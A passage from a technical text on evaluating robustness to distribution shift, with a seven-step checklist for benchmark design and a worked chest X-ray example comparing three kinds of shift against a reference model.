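The poorly matched images are harder for every method, including the reference model. Still, CLIPood was 6.3 points behind the reference on well-matched images and 18.7 points behind on the others, so difficulty can't explain the whole drop. One weakness of the division is that Teterwak and colleagues placed the threshold where accuracy began to rise, which guarantees some difference between the two groups. They also found that having a similar image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. Accuracy depended more on whether the network had learned to connect such images with the right label.

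Pretraining that improves results is good for a team that only wants a working model, but it becomes a problem when researchers credit the improvement to a training objective. They can reduce this risk by starting from random parameters if the dataset is large enough, or by reporting results for several kinds of pretraining.

### A checklist, applied to three splits

A team can examine an existing benchmark, or design a new one, in seven steps:

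1. Count the examples of every group in the training, validation and test data, and name the shift from the counts.
2. Make sure that anything meant to be unseen is missing from the validation data as well.
3. Report accuracy for each group or domain beside the average, with the number of test examples.
4. Train a reference model on data from the test distribution, using the same number of training examples and the same test set.
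5. Calculate how well a model would score in training and testing if it used only the suspected shortcut.
6. Compare many varied models, and check whether higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on any part of the test set.
7. Find out whether the pretraining data contain the supposedly new domain.

Suppose that three hospitals, A, B and C, each supply 1,500 chest X-rays for every combination of diagnosis and scanner type. The team sets aside 400 images of each combination from hospital C as a test set and never changes it. It then builds three training sets of 2,000 images, plus a reference set of the same size:

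| Training data | Reference | All groups present | One combination missing | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | C | C | C | A and B |
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 500 | 900 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 500 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 500 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 500 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| Training accuracy using only the scanner type | 50% | 90% | 95% | 50% |
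| Test accuracy using only the scanner type | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The same test images now measure three different shifts, and each requires its own validation data and main score:

| Decision | All groups present | One combination missing | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Subpopulation shift | Missing-combination shift | Domain generalisation |
| Validation data | All four groups from hospital C | The three training groups from hospital C | Hospitals A and B only |
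| Main score | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the missing group | Average accuracy at hospital C |
| Does GroupDRO's guarantee cover the test set? | Yes, with diagnosis-scanner groups | No | No |

Suppose the reference model correctly classifies 85% of the pneumonia patients on fixed scanners. Models trained on the other three sets score 60%, 35% and 75% on the same 400 images. For these patients, the changed proportions lower accuracy by 25 points, the missing combination by 50 and the new hospital by 10. Without the reference model, the team might attribute all 25 points of the third model's error to the new hospital. The standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points, so the differences are too large to be chance variation in the test images.

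The last split doesn't test whether a model relies on the scanner type, since that shortcut is useless in both training and testing. The team could make the shortcut useful in training by using 900, 100, 100 and 900 images from hospitals A and B. The test would then combine two shifts, and the team would need the "all groups present" model as a second reference to separate them. If the network's pretraining data included X-rays from hospital C, the team would also need to repeat the last test with a network that wasn't pretrained on them.
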